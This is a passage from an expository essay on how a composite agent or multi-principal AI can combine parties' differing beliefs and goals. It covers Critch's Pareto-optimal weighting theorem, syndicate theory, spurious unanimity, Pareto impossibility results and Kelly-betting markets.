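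The probabilities are conditional on the actions because the agent's choices give no evidence about the coin. It chose them without seeing how the coin had landed, and Alice and Bob both know its policy. The weights shift according to how well each of them predicted the results of the actions the agent took. If they made the same predictions about those results, the weights don't change, even if they disagree about other things. If they share all their beliefs, the two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

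### One prior with two goals attached

In one sense, the composite agent does have a single prior. It acts like a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of Alice's and Bob's, and with equal weights it treats a red cake as 50% likely. Since its plan is optimal for a single decision problem, it never has a reason to abandon the plan halfway through, unlike the committee that bought a rain ticket on Monday and sold it at a loss on Tuesday.

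But the coin determines what the agent should want as well as how the world works. After a red cake, the robot becomes more confident in Alice's forecasts and also cares more about whether Alice gets cake. Her correct forecast of the colour is no evidence that she deserves more, or that she would enjoy the cake more than Bob. She gains influence over the goal because Bob was willing to give up his share in a case he thought unlikely. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* describes the coin as a fiction that creates a correlation between "is" and "ought". Critch speculates there that a person who implicitly follows such a policy might experience the shift in weights as discovering the answer to a moral question.

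If the parties have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs, this complication disappears. The coin then determines only matters of fact, and the agent has one utility function and one prior, which is the mixture of the parties' priors. The two committee members who both wanted a fuller cash box are in this situation. When the parties differ in both beliefs and goals, the mixture is still a single decision problem, but its probabilities and utilities can no longer be separated, so the theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish does not apply to it.

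The weights also have to change for the mixture to be Bayesian. Ana and Ben from the village fair gave rain probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 before the forecast and 0.5 and 0.86 after it. With equal weights, their average starts at 0.4. Updating 0.4 by Bayes' rule gives 0.73, but an equal average of their new opinions is only 0.68. Ben had given a rain forecast a probability of 0.56 and Ana had given it 0.32, so the theorem raises Ben's weight to 0.64 and lowers Ana's to 0.36. With those weights, the average of their new opinions is 0.73, which matches the Bayesian update.

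*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) studies groups that can't keep such a record, because their preferences at any time depend only on their members' beliefs and desires at that time. It proves that if such a group maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and meets a continuity condition and a weak Pareto condition, it must take a weighted sum of its members' utilities and combine their probabilities by averaging the logarithms with fixed weights. The group then has one prior, separate from its goals, and accurate members gain no extra say over what it pursues. However, it gives up full Pareto optimality. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's group would consider red and green equally likely and would halve the cake, although both of them prefer the bet. Someone who wants a composite agent to have a single prior in the ordinary sense might reasonably accept this loss, but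 the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters* doesn't support that choice, because it assumes that full Pareto optimality is worth having.

This shift in weight doesn't bring Alice and Bob any closer to agreement. The agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge what would be good for Alice and Bob's to judge what would be good for Bob, even when one of them has very little weight left. Over a series of cakes, each red one multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each green one divides it by nine. If they started with equal weights, three more reds than greens would make the ratio 729 to 1, leaving Alice with nearly all the weight.

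A party with a small weight may also have no influence. A robot with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives Bob none of a red cake, because his weight would have to reach 1/3 before he got half. Many changes in weight don't affect what the agent does. For example, any starting weight for Alice between 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same policy. But a small change at a tipping point can reverse its behavior. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* compares the weights to exchange rates, since a party doesn't use up weight to get something done.

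### Wilson's syndicates

Economists had found the product of weight and probability about fifty years earlier. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups whose members make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, but differ in their probabilities and risk tolerance. Wilson asked when such a group has a utility function and a probability assessment of its own.

Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, sets out the condition for sharing money efficiently. In every state of the world, the product

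Pareto weight × member's probability of that state × member's marginal utility

must be the same for all members. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a sum of money instead of a cake, have equal Pareto weights, and value money by its logarithm, so that marginal utility is one divided by the amount received. The condition then gives Alice 90% of the money if the cake is red and 10% if it is green. These are the weights that the robot arrives at by Bayes' rule, though here each of them always gets something because money is easier to divide.

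This match depends on logarithmic utility. Gollier shows that the group's probabilities are a weighted arithmetic average of the members' only if all of them have it. The logarithmic blend is efficient if they all have the same utility function and their aversion to a given risk doesn't change with wealth. More generally, members who tolerate more risk have more effect on the group's probabilities. If someone with 30% of the group's total risk tolerance considers one state 1% likelier than another, and everybody else considers the two equally likely, the group acts as if the first were 0.3% likelier. Wilson found that the group's probabilities are independent of its wealth only if each member's risk tolerance is a linear function of wealth, with the same slope for all. Otherwise, the group acts on different probabilities when it is rich than when it is poor, even if no member has changed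 their mind, so an efficient group can lack a single prior even when all its members care only about money.

Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected part of Wilson's theory in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. They showed that linear contracts, under which each member's payoff is a straight-line function of the total, are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate whose members hold different beliefs.

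Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, found a sequential policy for a special case of the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*, in which the syndicate acts like one individual with probabilities compounded from its members'. *Servant of Many Masters* doesn't cite Wilson. Its theorem is much more general, because it allows any utility functions over whole histories and doesn't require the parties to have anything they can divide. When Filan asked why nobody had proved the theorem before 2017, Critch guessed that people who study sequential decisions and people who study disagreement had not combined their subjects. This is only partly right, since Wilson had combined them for the special case.

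### The frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They used a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 0.2 chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy for the mixture of the two problems and ran it in a world where moves always succeeded, as principal 1 believed.

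The agent first headed for goal 2, in the top right corner. Every successful move multiplied the odds in favour of principal 1 by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiplied them by about six. At frame 9, after eight successful moves in a row, the agent turned downward and went to goal 1. The researchers also ran the same policy in a world where moves could fail. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so when the first move failed, principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

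The researchers computed the policy to be optimal for the mixture, so these runs illustrate the theorem rather than test it. They also show how the arrangement looks to the losing principal. At each point on the agent's route, Desai and colleagues estimated the loser's expected reward by averaging over 100 continuations simulated in the loser's own model of the world. Principal 2 remained hopeful until frame 9, when its estimate dropped sharply. Its hope was reasonable given its beliefs, because it expected one move in five to fail, and a single failure would have permanently removed principal 1's influence. In the other run, principal 1's estimate collapsed after the first move.

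There was little further work on such agents in the next two years. Critch told Filan in December 2020 that a few people from different groups had become interested, but no lab had taken up the subject.

### Agreeing to the policy and keeping to it

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree, so by Aumann's result their priors must differ. Critch doubts that people are often in this position. In his experience, talking more about a disagreement that seems to persist always uncovers a confusion, a difference in how people use words, or information that only one of them had.

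If Bob is confident that the cake will be green because he has seen the baker's order book, Alice should want to read the book before she agrees to anything. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that she might give up some of her starting weight in return for the information, but leaves open how they would arrange the trade. This matters less for subagents that share all their observations. They might still change their minds by thinking longer about what they have seen, and Critch considers it a major shortcoming that the framework does not account for this.

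Because of this problem, Critch doesn't recommend the policy that his theorem describes. He told Filan that the theorem shows a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. A Pareto-optimal policy makes it as likely as possible that each party will prefer the joint plan to acting alone. But some parties may join only because they are wrong about what will happen, and those parties will lose their influence over the plan. He thought the most plausible harm was that people would use the formula as it stands, which would please everyone at the start and badly hurt some of them later.

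The parties may also have a reason to lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and Bob falsely says that red and green are equally likely. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob claims 0.5, so before the weights are rescaled, halving a red cake scores 28 and giving it all to Alice scores 27. The robot will therefore halve a red cake and still give Bob all of a green one. By his real beliefs, Bob now expects 29 instead of 27, while Alice expects only 18. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* lists honest reporting among its open problems, along with how to choose the starting weights, since a policy that gives everything to Alice is also Pareto optimal. The Nash product, a bargaining rule that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, would pick the policy worth 27 to each if both get nothing when they fail to agree.

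The agent also needs memory, because it can't settle a bet on an observation it has forgotten. *Servant of Many Masters* assumes that the agent remembers everything. The FrozenLake agent, however, needed only its current position and the current weights.

The policy must also bind the parties after one of them has lost, which is a harder requirement. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing. He accepted that possibility when he thought it had a 10% chance, but now he would prefer almost any other arrangement. If he could force the robot to halve the cake, and Alice could do the same after a green one, they would be back to 20 each. Critch and Russell briefly acknowledge that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets have been settled.

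Subagents that can't fully commit to a bet can still make a smaller one. Suppose that the loser can leave after seeing the colour but not later, and expects 10 from leaving. To keep Bob after a red cake, the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to halve the cake or give it all to Alice. The coin toss is worth 10 to Bob and 25 to Alice. If the robot does the same for Alice after a green cake, each of them expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 at the start, which is about halfway between always halving and the full bet.

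A robot with outside owners can keep to its policy when one of them objects. The parts of a composite agent have no separate agent to carry out their policy, so they need to be able to bind their own later conduct. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies the theorem to a coalition that chooses its own policy, but it assumes that the members can agree on a joint policy and follow it. Parts of a mind can't leave as Bob could, though a part that has lost its influence might still obstruct the others. How far influence can shift inside such an agent therefore depends both on how well its parts predict and on how much influence they can commit themselves to losing.

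## Whether bets between disagreeing parts are real gains

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from betting on the colour of their cake and only 20 from halving it, but Alice uses a probability of red of 0.9 and Bob uses 0.1. If the bet is judged for both of them with a single probability of red, p, Alice's expected payoff is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p), which add up to 30. Halving the cake gives a total of 40, so the bet lowers the total by 10 whatever p is, including Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.1.

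The bet causes a loss because the first half of the cake is worth 20 to each of them and the second half only 10, and the bet always takes a first half from one person to give the other a second half. If every half were worth 15, the bet would leave their combined value unchanged and would only settle who gets the cake.

Adding the utilities assumes that Alice's and Bob's are on the same scale, which many economists would dispute. The case against the bet doesn't need that assumption. Suppose both of them believed that red was 90% likely. The bet would be worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignored the colour, gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise halved it, Alice would still get 27 but Bob would get 6. If p is the probability they both assign to red, a lottery of this kind improves on the bet for any p above 2/3 or below 1/3, and simply halving the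 cake does so for any p in between. The only exceptions are p = 0 and p = 1.

Alice and Bob both want a bet that would be wasteful under any shared opinion that left the outcome uncertain. Under the theorem in *Servant of Many Masters*, their agreement is enough to make the bet an improvement, because the theorem defines a better policy as one that each party prefers according to its own beliefs.

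### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay written in 1997, argued that agreement of this kind is not a reason to act. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people favour the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest favour it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave their way of life intact, which is what they want. The two groups can't both be right about what the bridge will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but not the reasons for it. An observer deciding on the country's behalf has only those conflicting reasons to go on, and so has no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse it.

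Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both are at least 85% sure of winning. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they call it off. Gilboa and his co-authors say that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't say it should be stopped.

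A small difference of opinion is enough to produce such cases. Mongin proved that they arise whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, provided that events can be divided finely enough. Suppose Alice thinks a red cake is 60% likely and Bob thinks it is 55% likely. Both expect a spinner to stop on "yes" 87% of the time, whatever the cake's colour. Alice then gives "red and yes" a probability of about 0.52, and Bob gives it about 0.48. Both would rather Alice got the cake in that event and Bob got it otherwise than the other way round. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from voting, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all vote for a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with it.

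### Combining beliefs and goals separately

A composite agent could try to avoid the problem by combining its parts' probabilities into one prior and, separately, their utilities into one utility function, then maximising expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this can't work in general. They assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values, that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. A group can meet all of these conditions only by copying one member's beliefs.

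Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a group that obeys the same axioms of rational choice as its members. If the group must strictly prefer whatever all its members strictly prefer, then under some technical conditions it has to take its probabilities or its utilities from a single member. If the Pareto condition is made stronger, no rule can meet all the requirements.

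The cake shows where the pressure comes from. Let the group give Alice's utility a weight of w and Bob's 1 − w, and let p be its own probability of red. It values the bet at

30 × [wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)]

and halving at 20. With equal weights the bracket is always 1/2, so the bet is worth 15 and the group turns down something that both members want. To prefer the bet, the group has to lean heavily towards the same person in its beliefs and in its goals. If w and p are equal and favour Alice, for example, both have to be above about 0.79. That is the effect of one bet, and the theorems require the group to respect unanimity over every option that anyone could construct.

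The group cannot keep both the Pareto condition and rationality in the ordinary sense. *Servant of Many Masters* keeps the Pareto condition and lets beliefs and goals become entangled. Mongin thought that most writers preferred to give up the Pareto condition.

Making beliefs imprecise only partly solves the problem. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon about people who each hold a set of priors and prefer one option to another only if every prior in their set supports it. Such a group can satisfy the Pareto condition and still give weight to everyone's goals only if at least one prior is in every set. Nakamura then lets people regard some priors as more plausible than others. In that case the group has to ignore somebody's goals unless there is a prior that everyone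 considers the most plausible, and a slight difference is enough to break this condition. As Nakamura points out, these conditions resemble the one in *Sharing Beliefs*, so the parties avoid the impossibility roughly when they have nothing to bet about.

### Narrower rules about unanimity

If spurious unanimity causes the trouble, the natural repair is a Pareto rule that ignores it. Gilboa and colleagues count unanimity only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes of the options being compared. They proved that a group that follows this rule and maximises expected utility has a prior that is a weighted sum of its members' priors and a utility function that is a weighted sum of their utilities. The two sets of weights can differ.

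With equal weights, Alice and Bob's robot turns down the bet and splits the cake equally, as it would under Dietrich's rule. When it then sees that the cake is red, Alice's weight in its beliefs rises to 0.9, but the weights on their goals don't change. Her good forecast therefore gives her more influence over the robot's next forecast but no more cake. A composite agent like this has one prior in the ordinary sense, shifts its beliefs toward whichever part predicts best, and is immune to Dutch books.

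The rule can go wrong when people have private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that it can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that every member would drop if they pooled what they knew. Mongin had made a related point with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. Someone who drew a white ball gives a probability of 0.1 to the total number of white draws being even, because the other person would have to have drawn white too. If both report 0.1, any average of their opinions is also 0.1. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Parts of one agent that share all their observations don't have this problem.

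Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) proposed a more permissive test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. As in the usual rule, everyone affected by a change must prefer it by their own beliefs. There must also be a single probability distribution under which they would all prefer it, though nobody has to believe it. In their example of a trade that passes, a computer scientist is 90% confident in her start-up but unwilling to risk her own million dollars on it. An investor who is only 30% confident puts up the money for half the profit. The trade would make sense to both of them at either one's probability, because it moves risk to the person who minds it less.

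A pure bet can never pass, because no single distribution can make both sides expect to gain money. The bet only moves money from one side to the other, so under any one distribution their expected gains add up to zero. The cake bet fails in the same way, since 30p and 30(1 − p) would both have to be above 20, but they add up to only 30.

Failing the test doesn't mean that Alice and Bob should undo their bet. They both prefer it to halving, so halving doesn't dominate it either, and the rule leaves the two options unranked. The test's result also depends on which possibilities one includes. If Alice and Bob added an outcome that both considered impossible, in which betting gave each of them a whole cake, the bet would pass, because a person certain of that outcome would favour it on behalf of both. Gilboa and his co-authors admit this difficulty, but they don't want to restrict the test to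 beliefs that lie between the parties' own, because they argue that once somebody is clearly wrong, everybody might be.

The belief-neutral criterion in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) does make that restriction, which allows it to rank a bet below no bet. In the paper's example, the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson bet $100 on whether a pillow's stuffing was natural or artificial. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it was artificial. They agreed to cut the pillow open to find out, and that the winner would pay $50 for a new one. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50.

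Brunnermeier and his co-authors call an allocation inefficient if, under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, some other allocation is better for one party and no worse for the other. The better allocation can depend on which belief is used. At Stiglitz's probability, for instance, both men would do better if Wilson handed Stiglitz $80 and they left the pillow alone. The cake bet is inefficient in this sense, and halving the cake is efficient because it gives the highest total at every p.

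The criterion often gives no answer. If Wilson had thought the pillow was poisonous and that getting rid of it was worth $100, the bet would have been wasteful by Stiglitz's beliefs and worthwhile by Wilson's. The criterion can also favour disagreement, as in the markets Brunnermeier and his co-authors describe, where the hope of winning bets leads people to collect information that is useful to everyone. This could be a reason to let subagents bet even if the bets themselves are wasteful.

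A bigger difficulty for subagents is that the criterion assumes the planner knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted. Its inventors had in mind people who misread evidence, for example through overconfidence, and explicitly set aside people who merely start from different priors. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work and studies how a planner who fears that people's beliefs are distorted should choose among those beliefs. This justification doesn't cover parts of an agent that update perfectly and differ only in their priors, though the arithmetic of the cake applies to them just as well.

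People can agree spuriously even when their beliefs are identical, if those beliefs are imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider two politicians who both think the probability of some event could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would be worth 30 to the first politician if the event happened and −70 if it didn't, and the reverse to the second. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform has a positive expected value for the first if the probability is 0.8 and for the second if it is 0.2. If the group followed them, it couldn't say so either, even though the reform loses 40 in total whether or not the event happens.

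Kurata and Nakamura respond by having the group respect its members' shared reluctance only where they have the same tastes. The group must then keep every prior that all its members find plausible. In the example of the two politicians, the group would have to keep the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8. So under this rule, a composite agent whose parts are all unsure in the same way doesn't end up with a single prior.

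### A case for limiting the market

*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) showed that the conflict also arises outside odd examples like the cake, in a model where risk-averse people trade claims on future events. If two of them disagree about the probability of any sequence of events, an allocation that gives something to both and is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto optimal under any single true distribution. This follows from Gollier's condition for sharing money efficiently. People who use different probabilities must each get relatively more in the events they consider relatively likely, but the probabilities cancel when everyone uses the same distribution, so nobody's share should depend on who expected what.

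The same reasoning counts against takeovers, in which one trader gradually wins everything. If everyone discounts the future equally, an allocation that is optimal under one true distribution and gives everyone something keeps each person's consumption from falling towards zero. The traders may all have agreed to a process that ends in a takeover, but in this model no single prior would make it optimal.

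Choosing something better than free betting is harder. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If they trade freely, the first gets 60% of the money when it happens and 40% when it doesn't. An even split would be better for both of them only if the true probability is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Outside that range, the more accurate of the two does better by betting, and no fixed alternative is better for both of them at every true probability. Blume and his co-authors therefore simulated restrictions such as borrowing limits and transaction costs, and examined how wide a range of true distributions each one would improve welfare for. They report that some restricted markets do better than complete ones over much of the range of true distributions, by several standards of welfare. They also say they know of no welfare criterion, including the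 ordinary Pareto rule, that is compelling when beliefs differ.

The objection gets stronger with more parties. Blume and his co-authors imagine a project that will benefit only one of N groups, and each group is sure it will be that one. So everyone votes for the project, even though everyone knows it will make all but one group worse off.

### Overruling the parts

Defenders of the bet can reply that there is no neutral prior from which to overrule Alice and Bob. Brunnermeier and colleagues mention arguments, which Morris summarised in 1995, that rational people may differ in their priors just as they differ in their attitudes to risk. On that view, Bob made no mistake in expecting a green cake. Blume and colleagues partly agree, since they see no reason why the designer of a market should know the true distribution better than the traders do.

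This is a good reply to a planner who wants to impose a particular probability. It is weaker against the calculation for the cake, which uses Alice's and Bob's own probabilities. Alice expects to gain 7 from the bet and Bob to lose 17. Bob expects to gain 7 and Alice to lose 17. If each cares about the other's cake as much as their own, both can see without a neutral prior that the bet does more harm than good. Brunnermeier and his two co-authors call this harm an externality, judged by the beliefs of the person who causes it, though one of the three objects to the word. The remaining defence is that both parties consented and each would feel worse off if someone stopped them.

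Consent matters a great deal between separate people, who are usually entitled to make their own choices and live with the results. It is much less clear that the parts of one mind have this right. Suppose someone is torn between painting and medicine and would be happiest doing some of each, but the two parts disagree about next year's weather and bet all the person's future working hours on it. Whatever probability we assign to the weather, the person can expect a worse life than if they had divided their time, and both parts' consent to the bet would be little comfort. For parts like these, adding up their gains and losses seems more reasonable than it does for strangers.

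In another way, the defenders' reply is stronger for an agent than for a society, because a society can have a regulator who stands apart from the traders. A composite agent may have no opinions except those of its parts, so a prior that overruled them would have to come from a designer or another part. If the parts can bind themselves to a bet, they will want to make it, and they don't need an observer to agree that it is a gain. Spurious unanimity is therefore a reason to doubt that trade makes the whole agent better off, but it gives little reason to doubt that capable subagents would trade.

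The objection is weakest when the parts want the same thing, because then there are no disagreements about goals for disagreements about facts to cancel out. If every member of a committee expects a policy to leave more money in a shared cash box, any weighted average of their expectations is higher too, so the committee's mixture prior also favours the policy.

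## Kelly betting inside an agent and its match with Bayes' rule

Committee members who all want the committee to have more money can bet with each other for control over how it spends that money. The more they stake, the faster control changes hands. A member who stakes everything on every favourable bet maximises expected profit each time, but is almost certain to go broke over many bets. A member who always stakes the same small sum is safer but misses out on compound growth.

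Kelly betting means staking whatever amount maximises the expected logarithm of one's wealth. *KellyBench* (2026) recounts that John Kelly showed in 1956 that this also makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied a market in which every trader bets this way. They proved that the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and that wealth moves between traders exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule.

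### Stakes, prices and payouts

Suppose a wet ticket costs m and pays $1 if it rains, and a dry ticket costs 1 − m and pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader has wealth w and gives rain a probability of p. The trader spends s on wet tickets and the rest on dry ones, and so ends up with s/m if it rains and (w − s)/(1 − m) if it stays dry. The expected logarithm of wealth is

p ln(s/m) + (1 − p) ln((w − s)/(1 − m))

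The prices only add constants to this expression, so they don't affect the best choice of s. The maximum is where p/s = (1 − p)/(w − s), which gives s = pw. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely puts 80% of their money on rain and 20% on dry weather, whatever the tickets cost.

One wet ticket and one dry ticket together are worth $1, so the trader can hold cash instead of matching pairs. If p is above m, the trader then stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on rain, which is the usual form of the Kelly formula.

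To find the price, let the traders' wealth add up to 1, with trader i owning w_i and giving rain a probability of p_i. Together they spend the sum of w_i × p_i on wet tickets, and dividing by m gives the number of tickets they hold. If it rains, those tickets must pay out everything the traders own, because betting only moves money between them. The number of wet tickets is therefore 1, and

m = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + …

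For the two committee members who gave rain probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 and had $100 each, this is $0.55, the price at which they traded earlier.

After the weather is known, trader i's wealth becomes

w_i × p_i / m if it rains, and w_i × (1 − p_i) / (1 − m) if it doesn't.

After rain, this again gives A about $145 and B about $55. We can treat each trader as a hypothesis about the weather, and the trader's share of the money as the prior probability of that hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the same formula, with p_i as the likelihood and m as the overall probability of rain. A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and if both traders keep the same probabilities for the next day, the price of rain rises from $0.55 to $0.66.

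The influence weights in *Servant of Many Masters* follow the same rule because the joint policy is Pareto optimal. Here the rule holds because each trader separately chooses to maximise the logarithm of wealth.

Both members have a reason to take part, because each expects, by its own probabilities, that the logarithm of its wealth will rise by the relative entropy of its belief with respect to the price, which is about 0.14 for A and 0.13 for B. However, the derivation assumes that they take the price as given, and the match with Bayes' rule is exact only if they do. With only two traders, A could lower the price by asking for fewer tickets, and B could raise it by offering fewer.

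### How much worse than the best trader

Bayes' rule makes the best use of the evidence if one of the traders is right and each trader's starting share of the wealth is the correct probability that it is the right one. We usually can't guarantee this, so Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is how much worse the market does in total than its best trader. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

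The log loss of a forecast is the negative of its log score, so lower is better. Let L be the market's total log loss over all rounds, with the price as its forecast, and let L_i be trader i's total. Each round multiplies trader i's wealth by the probability that the trader gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the price gave to it. After any number of rounds, the trader therefore owns

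w_i × e^(L − L_i)

where w_i is the starting share. Nobody can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

for every trader, including the best one. With 100 traders who start with equal shares, the price can do worse than the best of them by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for every coin toss loses 0.69 per toss, so the whole cost of not knowing in advance whom to trust is less than the loss on seven tosses. It doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A trader who starts with a millionth of the money raises the limit only to 13.8, but one who starts with nothing gives no guarantee at all.

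The proof also shows that a trader's lead over the price in total log score equals the log of the factor by which its share of the wealth has grown. A trader whose share has grown from 1% to 20% has beaten the price by exactly ln 20, or about 3. The bound only guarantees that the price does well relative to the traders, so if they all forecast badly, the price can be bad too.

### A hundred traders who never learn

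Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth. Each had a fixed belief about how often an event would happen, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. Since the beliefs were fixed, the price moved only because money passed to traders whose beliefs had fitted the results better.

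After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened ten times, the richest traders were those who believed its frequency was about two thirds. The distribution of wealth closely matched a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, regardless of the order of the results. A Bayesian who started by considering every frequency equally likely would reach the same Beta distribution after seeing these results.

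Each of these traders is as dogmatic as the two coin watchers who were certain of 30% and 75% and could never agree, but their market learns about as well as a single open-minded observer. A composite agent can therefore learn from experience even if none of its parts do, so its learning doesn't show that their opinions have merged.

The researchers also found that when only some traders were Kelly bettors, the division of wealth within that group still followed Bayes' rule. The price cancels out of the formula when two Kelly bettors are compared, so if it rains, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities for rain. Other traders can affect the Kelly bettors' total wealth, but not how it is divided among them.

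### Trading before the result

Subagents might also revise their forecasts before an event is decided. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, extends the method to this case, using the example of two modellers, Bob and Alice, who forecast the home team's chance of winning a basketball game. They start with $50 each and trade again at the start of each quarter.

| Quarter | Bob's forecast | Alice's forecast | Price | Value of Bob's account |
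| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45.05 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 |

Bob first bets on the home team at 65%, then has to close the bet at 50% when he comes to agree with Alice. In the third quarter he bets against the team and again has to close at a loss. By the fourth quarter they agree, which cancels all their open bets, so Bob has lost $9.45 whoever wins the game. Their average log scores are equal because each made two forecasts of 80% and two of 50%. Alice gains because she reached each new opinion first.

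Influence can therefore move before anyone knows the outcome, though a single game may not move it far. Beuoy simulated 10,000 games played to 100 points, in which each side had a 50% chance of winning every point. A correct model bet against one that put the home side's chance at 53%. After 100 points, the correct model held 52.1% of the money on average. Against a model that overreacted to the most recent ten points, it held 58.2% at the same stage. By the end of the game, it was ahead of the overreacting model in 96% of games but ahead of the 53% model in only 55%, because a small, steady error is hard to detect, while a model that keeps changing its forecast for no good reason loses money on each change.

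### Where one agent ends and another begins

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of essays on maximising expected logarithms, uses a coin toss to illustrate another property of Kelly betting. Garrabrant and a friend have $100 each, and an outsider lets them bet on either side at even odds. Garrabrant thinks heads is 60% likely and the friend thinks it is 10% likely. Garrabrant puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, a net bet of $20 on heads. The friend makes a net bet of $80 on tails. A third person, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right.

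| | Probability of heads | Money | Bet | Money after heads | New probability of heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garrabrant | 60% | $100 | $20 on heads | $120 | 60% |
| Friend | 10% | $100 | $80 on tails | $20 | 10% |
| The two together | 35% | $200 | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 |
| Marge | 35% | $200 | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 |

The pair's new probability is the average of 60% and 10% with weights of $120 and $20, which is 74/140 = 37/70, or about 53%. Marge gets the same number from Bayes' rule. Garrabrant gave heads six times the probability his friend did, so Marge now considers him six times as likely to be right as his friend. On the next toss, Garrabrant stakes $24 on heads and the friend stakes $16 on tails, for a net bet of $8 on heads, which is the same bet Marge makes.

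The pair's bets have the same effect as a joint bet with the outsider plus a private bet over how the two split the proceeds. The joint bet leaves $140 after heads and $260 after tails. The private bet, made at the pair's own price of 35%, gives Garrabrant $120 after heads (6/7 of the money) and $80 after tails (4/13), the same amounts he would have had if he had bet with the outsider alone.

Any group of Kelly bettors acts like one Kelly bettor who has all their money and their average belief, weighted by wealth. Any member could itself be a group, because averaging the groups' beliefs by total wealth gives the same result as averaging all the individuals' beliefs by wealth. It therefore doesn't matter where one draws the boundary between a bettor and a group. One can also describe an ordinary Bayesian as a group of bettors, one for each hypothesis, where each bettor's money is the Bayesian's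 credence in that hypothesis.

This fails for people who stake everything on the outcome they think likelier. Garrabrant and his friend would each bet $100 on opposite sides, so their bets would cancel out, while Marge would bet $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this to majority rule, and Kelly betting to proportional representation. Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023), in *Condorcet Markets*, prove a version of the comparison for traders with equal wealth. If they all stake everything, the price is above one half exactly when most of them think the event is more likely than not. If they are Kelly bettors, the price is their average belief. In one example, five traders' probabilities for an event are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3. The all-in price is 0.4, which agrees with the majority, but the Kelly price is 0.52.

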